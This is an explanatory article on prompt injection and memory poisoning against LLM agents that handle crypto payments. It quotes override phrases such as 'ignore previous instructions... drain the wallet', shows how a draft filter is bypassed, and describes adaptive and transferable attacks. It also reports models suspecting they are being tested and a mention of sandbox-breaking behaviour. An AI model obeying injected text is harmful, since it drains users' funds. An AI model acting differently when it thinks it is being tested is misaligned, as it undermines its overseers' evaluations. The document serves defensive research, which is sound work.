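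| Memory system | Runs affected later, plain attack | Runs affected later, tuned attack | Poisoned retrievals that included a new copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 46% | 71% | 63% |
| Graphiti | 25% | 30% | 37% |
| Letta | 17% | 51% | 54% |
| Mem0 | 15% | 40% | 46% |
| Memora | 39% | 67% | 52% |

A run counts as affected if the agent did what the attacker wanted in at least one later session. Graphiti stored the attacker's text in full but did best against the tuned attack, because its searches return short facts about how people and things are related, and these facts often left the attack out.

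The last column, for the tuned attack, shows the attacker's instruction spreading. An agent retrieves the instruction and follows it, and the software then saves an account of what the agent did as a new entry that contains the instruction. A later search may return the original, the copy or both, and several matching entries can make the instruction look like an established rule.

Attacks worked less well on agents with a longer conversation history. When Yang and colleagues first filled the memory with about 50 harmless conversations, the attacker's text competed with more entries in each search and affected fewer later tasks in every system. It affected no later tasks in Letta but still affected 45% of Memora runs at least once, so a long history isn't a reliable defence.

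### Why deleting the source is not enough

When Alice corrects her description, the agent's memory doesn't change, because the saved text is a separate copy. Deleting that copy may not be enough either. The agent might have read the notice on Monday, summarized the day that evening, and used the summary on Tuesday to update its contacts. The contact entry would then hold the employee's address, with no obvious connection to the ENS record.

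Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, measured how much information survives deletion. In one test, a model turned long conversations into memories, and the researchers then tried to make the system forget 71 secrets from those conversations. After ordinary deletion, someone with access to all the files could recover 70 of the secrets, partly from backups and leftover database pages. Making the original messages unreadable only reduced that number to 67, because the model had copied the secrets into other memories. The study was about privacy, not attacks, but summaries copy false claims in the same way as secrets.

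Deleting poisoned entries works if someone finds them. In *MemPoison* (2026), removing the poisoned entry restored normal behaviour in more than 90% of the cases where the agent had been misled, across three levels of difficulty. But the researchers had planted the entry and knew which one it was. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that a repair should also reach summaries and other content derived from the bad entry, and that it covers only the derived content that someone has found.

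### Cleaning a memory

The most useful preparation is for the software to record, when it saves each entry, who wrote the text, which tool returned it, and which older memories the model was reading at the time. An operator who learns that Alice's description was poisoned can then find the summary and the contact entry as well as the original.

Ameur and colleagues show that this is safe only if the software records everything the model had in its context when it wrote the new memory. Guessing which parts the model used can miss one. But the complete record makes deletion much more destructive, because a summary counts as a descendant of every message the model read. If the operator deletes a random share *p* of all messages, a memory written from *f* messages survives with a probability of about

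(1 − *p*)^*f*.

With *p* = 1%, 27% of memories survive when *f* = 130 and 96% survive when *f* = 4. The measured losses were close to these predictions. Deleting 1% of messages erased 73.0% of memories when the model summarised whole sessions, but 3.8% when it processed four messages at a time. Writing memories from small pieces of text therefore makes them much easier to repair. The software can also rebuild lost summaries from the remaining messages, but it has to run the model again.

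Some direct evidence shows that recording where entries came from helps against attacks. *memorywire* (2026) tested seven ways to clean up 30 planted entries. Deleting every entry from an untrusted source worked best, scoring 0.64 out of 1, where doing nothing and wiping the whole memory both score zero. It failed when the attacker's instruction was inside an otherwise legitimate entry from a trusted source, as did every other automatic method that didn't also destroy the good information. A person has to review such entries. The test came from the designers of the format that did best in it, so someone else needs to repeat it.

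Many systems don't keep a usable record of where memory entries came from. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, reports that developers mostly log origins for accountability and lose them when the software condenses old memories, which is when they matter most. Origins can also help prevent harm. *MemLineage* (2026) proposes that software use them to refuse a sensitive action that depends on an entry from a stranger.

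Separating users' memories would have stopped the attack from Discord to X, because the victim's session would never have loaded the attacker's messages. But separation would make an agent less useful to a DAO, whose members may want it to remember what the group discussed. As a compromise, such an agent could use shared memory in conversation but only the user's own history when it prepares a payment. Separation doesn't help if the user's own agent saved a stranger's text, as in the tests by Pulipaka and colleagues.

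Deleting memories after a set time limits how long a false one can do harm, but it removes good memories as well. The closest test of this tradeoff is in *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026), which repairs a poisoned memory by weakening suspect entries and then restoring the harmless ones. Without the restoring step, one agent's accuracy was 38%, compared with 61% at the best setting. A time limit also wouldn't stop an attack that succeeds before the memory expires. For payments, it's often better not to save the address at all. An agent that looks up the address record each time it pays Alice has no saved address for an attacker to replace.

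Rollback means restoring a copy of the memory from before the attack. If the operator knows when the attack began, rollback removes every descendant at once, including those nobody has found. It also removes everything the agent has learned since then. More selective repairs are meant to avoid this loss, but they often fail. In *MemSecBench* (2026), selective repairs removed the poison and kept the good memories in 56.1% of successful attacks. The failures came more often from losing good memories than from leaving bad ones.

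Even a complete repair may not last if the source is still there. If a dishonest Alice wrote the notice herself and won't remove it, the agent may read and save it again the next time a user pays her. The operator therefore has to stop the lookup tool from returning the description before restoring the old memory.

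## Filtering and labelling text before the model reads it

If a lookup tool stops returning a field, strangers can't use that field to reach the model, but the agent also loses any useful information in it. Developers often prefer to remove or mark the parts that look dangerous and then pass the text on. Web developers faced the same choice in 2017 with token names that put browsers at risk.

### A token name that ran as a program

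EtherDelta was a website for trading Ethereum tokens, including ones it had never listed. For an unlisted token, the page used to show the address of the token's contract. Then the developers decided to fetch the token's name from the contract and show that instead, because it was easier to read. HackerNoon's *How one hacker stole thousands of dollars worth of cryptocurrency* describes how an attacker exploited the change in September 2017:

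1. The attacker created a token contract whose name contained a small program in JavaScript, the language that browsers run.
2. The attacker posted links to that token's EtherDelta page in cryptocurrency chat rooms.
3. When someone followed a link, the page inserted the name into its own code, and the visitor's browser ran the program.
4. The program copied the secret keys of the visitor's wallets and sent them to the attacker, who emptied the wallets by hand.

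One victim lost about $6,000. Gerard (2017), in *The EtherDelta hack*, puts the attacker's takings at several thousand dollars. People who used EtherDelta through a separate wallet program such as MetaMask were apparently safe, because MetaMask never gives the key to the page. EtherDelta's team fixed the flaw within hours by passing what the site read from token contracts through a sanitising function. (The better-known EtherDelta hack came three months later and had nothing to do with token names. SiliconANGLE's *EtherDelta is the latest cryptocurrency exchange to be hacked* (2017) reports that a hacker redirected the site's visitors to a fake copy.)

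NFTs later caused a similar problem. In *Check Point Research Prevents Theft of Crypto Wallets on OpenSea*, Barda, Zaikin and Vanunu (2021) of the security company Check Point investigated reports from people who had lost their cryptocurrency after receiving free NFTs on the marketplace OpenSea. They found that an attacker could put a script in an NFT's image file. Check Point warned that attackers could have used the flaws to empty users' wallets, although the victim still had to approve a transaction. OpenSea fixed the problem within an hour and then checked 4.4 million files in SVG, an image format that can contain scripts. It found 77 that might have been related and concluded that none was malicious, so the reported thefts may have had another cause.

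### Why escaping works for a browser

A browser reads a page according to a fixed grammar. In ordinary page text, only the character "<" can open a tag, and a tag can introduce a script. Escaping replaces that character with a short code, which the browser displays as "<" but never treats as the start of a tag. A developer who escapes a token name there knows that it will stay text, whatever its author wrote. Other parts of a page have different rules, which developers sometimes get wrong but can look up.

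A language model has no such grammar. An instruction to send money consists of ordinary letters and spaces, none of which marks it as an instruction, so escaping characters doesn't change what it means to the model. Even when a format has special characters, the model may not interpret them by the format's rules, as Choi and colleagues found with forged records.

A filter for a model's input has to predict from the wording which texts are dangerous. It will miss some attacks and damage some harmless text. Making it stricter means it misses fewer attacks but damages more harmless text.

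### A draft standard for on-chain text

Merlini Ferrão proposed a filter in "On-Chain Input Trust Boundaries for ERC-8004 Agents", the draft in which he argued that on-chain injection is worse because the text is permanent. He posted it on the Ethereum Magicians forum on 14 May 2026 to get comments before formally submitting it, but he doesn't appear to have submitted it since. He and several co-authors have instead filed a narrower proposal, ERC-8299, which was awaiting review by Ethereum's editors when he last reported on it. ERC-8004 itself still had draft status at the end of April 2026, although its registries were already in use.

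Under the May draft, an agent publishes a manifest, a file that describes the agent and lists the sources it reads. For each source, the list gives the permitted fields, a maximum length, and whether the filter applies. The agent's software must drop any field that isn't listed and should reject any source that isn't listed.

The list of permitted fields is the most useful part for a payment agent. If the agent permits only the name field from ENS, Alice's description never reaches the model. But the draft's defaults for ENS are the name, picture and description, so a developer who accepts them lets in the description, which is the field this agent most needs to keep out.

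Under the draft, the agent's own manifest is also trusted by default and can skip the filter. This is risky if someone has bought the agent's registration and replaced the manifest while the seller's program is still running.

Merlini Ferrão says his own system already applies these measures, but outsiders can't inspect the code, which he is keeping private until an audit. The live agent he links to as a demonstration had declared no sources. The draft allows this to accommodate older agents. When an agent declares no sources, the software filters everything and logs a warning, but the manifest doesn't show what the agent reads.

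### The draft's own example

To illustrate the filter, Merlini Ferrão uses an ENS record that tells the agent to ignore its previous instructions and drain the wallet. The filter processes it in four steps:

1. It cuts the text to the maximum length. The draft's sample limit for ENS is 500 characters and the malicious record has 49, so nothing changes.
2. It searches for fourteen patterns, of which ten are English phrases, such as "disregard" and "you are now", and four are markers that some chat formats use. It finds "ignore" and replaces it with "[redacted]".
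3. It removes 28 invisible control characters. The record contains none.
4. It puts a provenance label, "[on-chain:ens]", in front of the text.

The model receives the label, the redaction mark and the rest of the sentence, which still ends with "drain the wallet". The filter removed the word meant to make the model abandon its task but left the harmful request intact. The model may well refuse, since the label and the redaction mark both make the text look suspicious, but the wallet's safety again depends on the model's judgment.

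An attacker can write a message that matches none of the fourteen patterns. Alice could politely ask for the whole balance, and the filter would only add a label. It would do the same with the false notice that alice.eth has a new payment address. The phrases are also all in English, and some of the messages that Xiong and colleagues found on Ethereum were in Chinese.

The filter also searches for phrases before it removes control characters, so a phrase with a control character in the middle passes the search and becomes whole again when the character is removed. Swapping the two steps would fix this. Line breaks survive in either order, so a description can still imitate a separate record.

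### Harmless text that the filter damages

Words such as "ignore" and "override" are common in text that has nothing to do with agents, so a filter that redacts them can remove information an agent needs. For example, a token's description might warn buyers that the owner can override the limit on fees. If the filter redacts "override", an agent judging the token can't tell what the owner can do to the limit.

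The filter damages security warnings most, because they often tell people what to ignore. If a project writes "Ignore anyone who offers you a refund", the filter leaves only "anyone who offers you a refund". A model might infer the missing word, or it might misread the rest as the start of an offer.

The filter removes "From now on" from a governance proposal that begins "From now on, the treasury will pay its suppliers monthly". The reader can do without that phrase, but a summary should describe the proposal as its author wrote it, and the filter gives the model a different text. The draft includes no measurement of how often this happens. A developer could easily estimate it by running the filter's list of phrases over a few thousand real token descriptions and proposals.

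Merlini Ferrão concedes that new wording, lookalike characters, encoded text and attacks spread over several sessions may get past the list, and he writes that developers should treat untrusted sources as hostile whatever the filter does. He also wants someone to maintain the list and add newly documented attacks. That would help against copied attacks, but it would also add to the phrases that honest writers can't use.

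### What the label tells the model

The label shows that a text came from ENS, which is useful if the model would otherwise have to guess, but it doesn't identify the writer. Alice's description, the user's own description, a name the user typed and a notice a stranger wrote would all carry "[on-chain:ens]". A label that named the record and its owner would be better.

The label also marks only the beginning of the text. If more material follows, the model has to infer where Alice's words end and the tool's output resumes. And Alice can type a fake label into her description. The draft calls for refiltering any message that already contains a label, but the filter doesn't remove labels, so the fake would remain.

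Merlini Ferrão asked the forum's readers whether the explanation of where data came from belongs beside the data or in the developer's instructions. He prefers to put it beside the data, partly because the label then stays in place when a developer changes the instructions. Developers can do both by labelling the text and explaining the label in the instructions.

### Limits on calls between agents

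Agents also receive text from other agents, and one deceived agent can pass an attack on to the next. The draft therefore lets an operator set three limits: a maximum distance *m* from the original human request, a setting *t* for whether the agent may pass trust on, and a list *C* of tools that other agents may use through it. A calling agent gives its own distance *d*, counted from 1, and the set *R* of tools it wants. The receiving agent rejects the call if

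*d* ≥ *m*, or *t* is false and *d* > 0, or *R* contains a tool that is not in *C*.

These rules are stricter than the draft's explanation suggests. Every call from an agent has a distance of at least 1, so an agent rejects all such calls if *t* is false or *m* is 1. The draft's sample settings have both, so no other agent can call the sample agent, although its list allows them to use two tools. For the agent to accept even a direct call, the operator has to raise *m* to 2 and set *t* to true, which declares that the agent may pass trust on.

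The more serious flaw is that the receiving agent relies on the caller to identify itself. The caller does this in a header, a line it writes at the top of its request. If the header is missing, the receiving agent must treat the caller as human and skip all three checks. An agent can therefore avoid the checks by leaving the header out. It can also claim a distance of 1 when the true distance is 5.

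The header is untrusted input, just like Alice's description, because the caller writes it and has no authority to change the receiving agent's limits. If the header is missing, the draft assumes the caller is human, so that existing callers, which don't send one, keep working. A safer rule would give an unidentified caller the fewest permissions. Agents could also sign their requests with the key of the wallet in their ERC-8004 registration. The signature would identify the calling agent, but not show how far it was from a human.

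### A log of hashes

The last part of the draft is a public log. After each significant action, the agent's software should record separate hashes of the filtered input, the reply, and the main settings in the manifest, including the model and the declared sources. If an operator quietly changes the model or adds a source, the settings hash changes and anyone can notice. The log can also help an investigator with a copy of the suspected input confirm that the agent received it.

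The agent's operator writes this log, so it is evidence only of what the operator chose to record. Merlini Ferrão acknowledges that an agent can log the correct hashes while taking other actions it doesn't log. A failure to write an entry must not delay the agent or produce an error for the caller, so an entry can go missing without the caller knowing. The log can also reveal requests that are easy to guess, such as "pay 100 USDC to alice.eth", because anyone can hash a guess and compare it with the logged hash.

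Because the log covers only the filtered input, it can't reveal what the filter removed or whether it ran at all. Merlini Ferrão, in *ERC-8299*, adds the missing pieces. With *H* for the hash function, *x* for the original input, *s* for a reference to the published filter rules and *y* for the filtered input, the software commits to

*h*₁ = *H*(*x*), *h*₂ = *H*(*s*, *h*₁) and *h*₃ = *H*(*y*).

Anyone who has the original input can run the published filter on it, hash the result and compare the hash with *h*₃. He told a reader who asked that the first version does not verify that the software applied the filter correctly, and only lets people challenge an incorrect result. A challenge also requires that someone kept the original input.

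In a discussion of the May draft on the Ethereum forum, he agreed that a hash of the manifest is evidence of what entered the model's reasoning but does not prove what ran. Even a perfect record would not solve the main problem, because a correctly applied filter still passes the ENS example with its request to drain the wallet intact.

### Spotlighting and detectors

Before the draft appeared, Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft had tested three stronger forms of marking in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024). They put markers around the untrusted text, inserted a special character between all its words, or encoded the whole text in a form that the model had to decode. Each time, they told the model what the marking meant and told it not to follow instructions in the marked text. Marking every word solves the problem of a label that appears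 only at the start, because every part of the untrusted text then carries the mark.

In tests on OpenAI's GPT models of the time, spotlighting reduced the attack success rate from more than 50% to less than 2%. Encoding the text worked best but needed a capable model, since a weaker one made mistakes in decoding. The attacks were fixed and written without knowledge of the defence.

Labelling has worked less well on agents. Tags around text from X stopped a simple attack on the ElizaOS agent, but failed to stop it once the wallet's owner had made a genuine transfer. Labelling text also gives a model no reason to doubt a false claim in it, such as the notice about Alice's new address.

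A detector is a separate model that checks incoming text for attacks. It can recognise a rephrased instruction that a phrase list would miss. But detectors are trained to find instructions, so they do badly on attacks that contain none, such as Choi and colleagues' forged records and Patlan and colleagues' false memories.

False alarms are a problem even for a good detector, because attacks are rare. Suppose an agent reads 100,000 texts, ten of which are attacks, and its detector catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts. It will raise about 1,000 false alarms and nine or ten real ones. If software drops every flagged text, the agent loses about 1,000 harmless texts, which may be worthwhile if the agent controls a wallet. A person who has to review the alarms will probably stop reading them carefully.

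### Attackers who adapt

Testing a defence against a fixed set of attacks measures how well it works against people who don't know about it. A thief targeting a particular wallet can study the defence before attacking.

In 2025, Zhan, Fang and colleagues designed attacks for eight defences, including detectors and changes to the prompt. Their paper, *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, reports that the attacks succeeded more than half of the time against each defence. The agents used small open models, which may have made them easier to attack.

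*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, is the stronger study. It tested twelve defences, including spotlighting and several detectors, against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get forbidden answers from a model). The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

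The researchers could try many attacks and observe the results. An attacker who writes an ENS record may not be able to test the victim's agent repeatedly. But if the agent is a public product, the attacker can open an account and test attacks on a copy, and some detectors are free to download. The attacker can then refine the text in private, at no risk, and pay the network fee once for the version that works.

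More recent tests on agents with memory fit the same pattern, since Yang and colleagues' tuned attacks did better than their plain one on every memory system. No one seems to have published a similar test of the draft standard's filter. Such a test would probably be quick, because the filter covers so little wording.

Filters and labels are still worth having where they are easy to add and run, because many attackers copy old attacks without adapting them. But an operator can't use a detector's success rate on old attacks to estimate how often it will stop a determined thief.

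### Passing on only typed values

Before EtherDelta's developers added token names, the page for an unlisted token showed only a contract address, which has a fixed format and so could not contain a program. Agents can be protected in the same way if a tool passes the model only values with a narrow type, such as an address, an integer within a set range or an item from a fixed list, and drops everything else.

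For the payment to alice.eth, it would work like this:

1. The user names alice.eth and the amount.
2. The lookup tool fetches the address record and nothing else.
3. Ordinary software checks that the result is a valid address. If it isn't, the tool returns one of a few fixed error codes.
4. The model receives the address and requests a payment of 100 USDC to it.

Alice's order, the employee's notice and a forged record inside the description never enter the context, so no detector has to recognise them. The error codes matter because a smart contract that rejects a call can return a message written by the contract's author, and a tool that passes on that message lets free text back into the context.

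This works only if the type is narrow. The draft standard allows an agent to read values that contracts return as raw strings of up to 500 characters, which are still free text. A fixed list is safest when the developer writes it, because a list of token names taken from the blockchain contains text written by strangers.

A typed value can still be false, as when an oracle reports a wrong price or an attacker supplies a lookalike address. The type only limits what an attacker can do with the value. A false price can trigger a sale the user has already set up for that price, but it can't contain an instruction to empty the wallet.

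The main cost is that many tasks need words.

| Task | Typed values the agent can use | Can it do the task? |
|---|---|---|
| Pay alice.eth | Address | Yes |
| Report a balance | Integer | Yes |
| Sell ether below a set price | Price and time of the reading | Yes |
| Buy a token the user has identified by its address | Address, price, amount | Yes |
| Choose another agent to hire | Price, ratings, service category | Partly |
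| Judge a token from its project's description | Supply, age, number of holders | Partly |
| Explain a message in a transaction | Sender, time, amount | No |
| Summarise a governance proposal | Deadline, sum requested | No |

A wallet program can show some of the lost information directly to the user. For example, it can display Alice's description, with special characters escaped, without giving it to the model. The user might still believe a false notice in the description, but she could call Alice before paying.

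This doesn't help with the last two tasks, where the user wants the model to read the text for her. An assistant that returned only a proposal's deadline and the requested sum would be safe from anything in the proposal's wording, but the DAO's members would still have to read the proposal themselves.

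## Training models to ignore injected instructions

An agent that summarises a governance proposal has to read text written by strangers, even if its developer filters all other input well. The company that makes the model can train it to read such text without following any instructions in it. Some recent models trained this way resist most known attacks, but security specialists disagree about whether training can ever be enough for an agent with a wallet.

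### Ranking instructions by source

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) argued that models were easy to hijack because they often gave a stranger's text the same priority as the developer's instructions. It proposed ranking the developer's message first, the user's messages next and tool results last. When instructions conflict, the model should follow the higher-ranked one.

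They taught GPT-3.5 Turbo this ranking with two kinds of examples. For instructions that fit together, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts and placed the parts at different ranks. They then trained the model to write the poem it would have written for the whole request. For conflicting instructions, they mostly trained the model to answer as if the lower-ranked one were absent. In an example based on alice.eth, the description would contain an order to send the whole balance, and the correct output would still be a payment of 100 USDC.

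The training raised robustness by up to 63% on the main tests and by up to 34% against kinds of attack that were not in the training examples, including instructions in the results of tools other than web browsing. But the model became more likely to refuse harmless requests that looked like attacks. Wallace and colleagues expected that strong attacks would still succeed, and left open whether models could become robust enough for high-stakes agents.

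Later researchers refined the ranking. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five levels and penalises the model more for breaking a rule near the top. OpenAI now ranks system, developer, user and tool messages in that order, and Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, express the rule as a formula. Let *C*ᵢ be the set of responses that satisfy the instructions at rank *i*, and *B*ᵢ the set still allowed after considering that rank. Starting with all possible responses,

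*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ if some response is in both sets, and *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

If the user asks for a payment of 100 USDC and Alice uses her description to demand all 1,000, no response satisfies both, so the model ignores the description. But if Alice instead asks the agent to also send 50 USDC to her brother, the agent can make both payments, so the formula, read literally, allows it to follow her instruction.

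Wallace and colleagues avoided this by training the model to ignore every instruction it finds while browsing or using tools. A developer can also add a higher-ranked rule against payments the user didn't request. With either measure, Alice has no authority to order payments, which ranking instructions alone doesn't ensure.

### Training against an attacker that adapts

A model trained on a fixed set of attacks may learn only to resist attacks like those. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues therefore generated new ones throughout the training of GPT-5-Mini:

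1. The researchers prepared simple tasks. Each had a high-ranked instruction, such as never to reveal a PIN, and a short program to check whether a response followed it.
2. A second model wrote a lower-ranked message meant to make GPT-5-Mini break the rule. It tried the message on the current version of GPT-5-Mini, received the result, and revised the message until it stopped or ran out of tries.
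3. GPT-5-Mini produced several responses to the final message.
4. The program scored them, and the training made high-scoring responses more likely.

The second model never changed, but its attacks became harder because it tested them on the first model, which kept improving. The researchers also made harmless requests look like attacks, such as a request for a password that wasn't secret, and counted a refusal as a failure. When they left these requests out, average robustness rose from 94.1% to 95.7%, but helpfulness on OpenAI's safety tests fell from 77% to 61%.

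The trained model resisted every attack in one of OpenAI's fixed sets of prompt injections, while the original model resisted 44%. In a harder test, OpenAI recruited 127 remote workers who could revise their attacks, and offered them bounties for making the model break the rules in these simple tasks.

| Version | Average attempts per task | Tasks in which the attacker succeeded | Success per attempt |
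|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 33 | 36.2% | 1.5% |
| After training | 52 | 11.7% | 0.4% |
| After training, with a monitor | 43 | 7.1% | 0.2% |

The monitor was a second run of the same model that checked each response for a broken rule. The training clearly helped, but patient human attackers still succeeded in more than a tenth of tasks against a model with a perfect score on a fixed test set. Another model, trained specifically to attack the finished version, had a low success rate at first, but that rate kept climbing, though more slowly when the monitor was used.

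*When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that training a model to respect source labels also makes a forged label more useful to an attacker. If Alice can make her description look like a message from the user, the training makes the model more likely to follow the instructions in it.

### The public competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports on a competition hosted by the security company Gray Swan AI with help from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon and the British and US governments' AI institutes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, in which agents used tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if it caused a particular harmful action and left no sign of it in the agent's final message to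 the user.

The participants succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, both models from 2025. Even against Opus 4.5, participants found at least one working attack in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro they found one in all 37. Successes on each model grew roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas.

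The conditions favoured the attackers. They could read the conversation up to the attack and knew which action to aim for, and the organisers had turned off the companies' filters. Most models also ran without their reasoning mode, which may help a little against attacks. When the researchers reused successful attacks on Kimi K2, 30% worked with reasoning and 35% without it. Dziemian and colleagues call the competition's success rates an upper bound for attacks that get a single turn. That seems too strong, because the participants were competing for a share of $40,000 and a thief might work harder for a wallet that holds more.

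To test whether attacks transfer between models, the researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker who doesn't know which model an agent uses therefore has a better chance with an attack developed against the most resistant model available. One template, which presented the agent's situation as a simulation, worked with small changes in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

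### The same text in different places

Whether a model follows an injected instruction also depends on where the model finds it. In *Where You Inject Matters*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) put identical attack text in 36 locations across 30 long tasks and counted only the runs in which the agent read it. They call the differences between locations the "trust region effect", though they measured behaviour, not trust.

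An agent running GPT-5.4 obeyed injected instructions 2.6 times as often when they were in a project's README or TODO file as when they were in a code or data file. For example, when told to make a secret list of all the files, it did so in 86% of runs if the instruction was in the README, 30% if it was in a data file and 19% if it was in a code file. In tool-use tasks, GPT-4o obeyed instructions at the end of a text 51% of the time and instructions at the start 40% of the time. For GPT-5.4 in coding tasks, the difference between the two positions was less than one percentage point.

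The study didn't test blockchain data, but it included the memo field of an incoming bank transfer, which resembles a message in an Ethereum transaction. On GPT-4o, that field ranked fifth of the seven types of location tested, below web pages and above email. The order varied between models, so a developer can't assume that a rate measured on one field applies to another. The description in an ERC-8004 registration file may be riskier than a token name, since it explains how to use a service, as a README does.

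When the injected text failed to influence GPT-5.4 in the tool-use tasks, the model explicitly rejected it only a third of the time and otherwise continued with the task. The user was safe either way, but an operator who relies on the model to report attacks will miss most of them.

### Newer models and system cards

Guo, Liu and colleagues at the University of Chicago, Microsoft and elsewhere also compared models from several companies. The table shows how often each model obeyed one fixed attack text.

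| Model | Tool use | Coding | Workplace apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.3% | 12.2% | 3.8% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.2% | 14.4% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19.3% | 67.0% | 65.3% |

A rate near zero in this table means only that a model resists the specific text tested. The researchers also trained a small model to write attacks against GPT-4o, then used it on GPT-5.4 without further training. Its attacks succeeded in 33.3% of 30 tool-use cases, while three standard templates inserted in the same places never succeeded. Their published example imitates the start of a user's message, which can help an attacker when a model ranks instructions by their source. They report this test only for GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.6 and the newer Claude models might have done better.

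AI companies publish their own test results for new models in system cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection evaluation in the card. A wallet developer can't work out the chance of theft from the company's own comparison with its previous model, because that requires a success rate and the number of attempts behind it. In OpenAI's test with paid workers, for example, one trained model failed in 0.4% of attempts and 11.7% of tasks.

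Tests may also be getting harder to interpret. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic found that its November models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, expressed suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour outside tests harder to predict. A model that ignores an injection because the injection looks like a test might be less careful with a real one.

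### Can training be enough?

The OpenAI researchers are fairly optimistic. Wallace and colleagues were confident in 2024 that much more training data would bring large improvements, and Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues suggest training the attacking and defending models together. The best evidence for this view is that training has already helped a lot. It cut the paid workers' success by two thirds, and the newest models in the table almost never followed an attack text that worked on GPT-4o 44% of the time.

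In the competition, attacks succeeded 17 times as often against the most vulnerable model as against the most resistant one. General ability, as measured by a science exam, explained little of the difference. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more. If so, the companies with the weakest results could improve a lot by adopting better methods, but they can't rely on greater capability alone to solve the problem.

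David C, of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, doubts that training can remove the risk, because a model has no separate input for data. He calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". Hardy proposed fixing his confused compiler by changing how it received permissions, but David C expects a model to remain confusable whatever its developers do. He advises designers to plan for the remaining risk, and not to use a language model in a system that can't tolerate it.

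Later results fit his view. Every model in the competition failed at least sometimes, and attackers trained for the purpose did much better than fixed attack texts. Training a model to ignore injected instructions also does little against forged data, which contains no instructions.

The two sides partly agree. David C accepts that these methods make attacks harder, and Wallace and colleagues describe training as a complement to measures such as asking the user to approve actions. Neither side has shown that the failure rate can reach zero, or that it must stop falling at some particular level. The main question they leave open is how low the rate has to be, which depends on how often agents read hostile text and what they can lose.

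### A thousand readings

Suppose an attacker puts one text in a public store and it fools an agent in 0.1% of readings. If each reading succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* readings is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

The expected number of successes is *np*, or one. A developer who tested the same text 100 times would have a 90% chance of seeing no successes, and might conclude that the agent was safe.

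If better training cut the rate to 0.01%, the chance of a theft would fall to about 10% over 1,000 readings, but it would return to 63% if agents became popular enough to read the text 10,000 times.

The attacker's costs set a demanding standard. If each success steals *L* and posting the text costs *c*, the attack pays on average whenever *npL* is greater than *c*. With 1,000 readings, 1,000 USDC per theft and a network fee of five cents, training would have to push *p* below

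0.05 / (1,000 × 1,000) = 0.00000005,

or one in 20 million, to make the attack unprofitable. This leaves out the attacker's work. If writing the text takes $1,000 worth of effort, the attacker only breaks even at 0.1%, but can reuse the text elsewhere.

### When many agents fail together

The 63% figure is based on the assumption that one agent's failure doesn't make another's more likely. That would be reasonable if the agents used unrelated models and read different texts, but in a public store, many agents may run the same model on the same token name. Their outputs can still differ, because users make different requests and model outputs are usually partly random. But a text that fools a model once is much more likely than average to fool it again. When Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks that had beaten Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again on the same model.

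Let ρ be the correlation between the outcomes of any two readings. If one reading succeeds, another succeeds with probability *p* + ρ(1 − *p*), which is close to ρ when *p* is small. The expected number of thefts is still *np*, but the standard deviation, which measures how far the number typically is from that average, becomes

√(*np*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)).

The table shows three ways to get an average success rate of 0.1%, with 1,000 agents that each read the same text once.

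| How attacks succeed | Chance of any theft | Average number of thefts if there are any | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each reading has an independent 0.1% chance | 63% | 1.6 | 1 |
| One text in 500 works, in half of its readings | 0.2% | 500 | 22 |
| One text in 1,000 works, in all of its readings | 0.1% | 1,000 | 32 |

If each theft takes 1,000 USDC, the expected loss is 1,000 USDC in every row. In the first row, the agents will probably lose a total of 0, 1,000 or 2,000 USDC. In the second, they almost always lose nothing but occasionally lose about 500,000 USDC. Given the reruns in the competition, the second row is more realistic than the first for agents that share a model, though agents with more varied tasks would probably fail together less often.

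A long period without thefts is therefore weak evidence that the agents are safe, and it is even weaker if an attacker can test wordings in private before publishing one. The 0.2% in the second row is the chance that a text picked at random works. At that rate, an attacker who tests 1,500 wordings has a 95% chance of finding at least one that works. The attacker then publishes that text, and about half of the agents that read it lose money.

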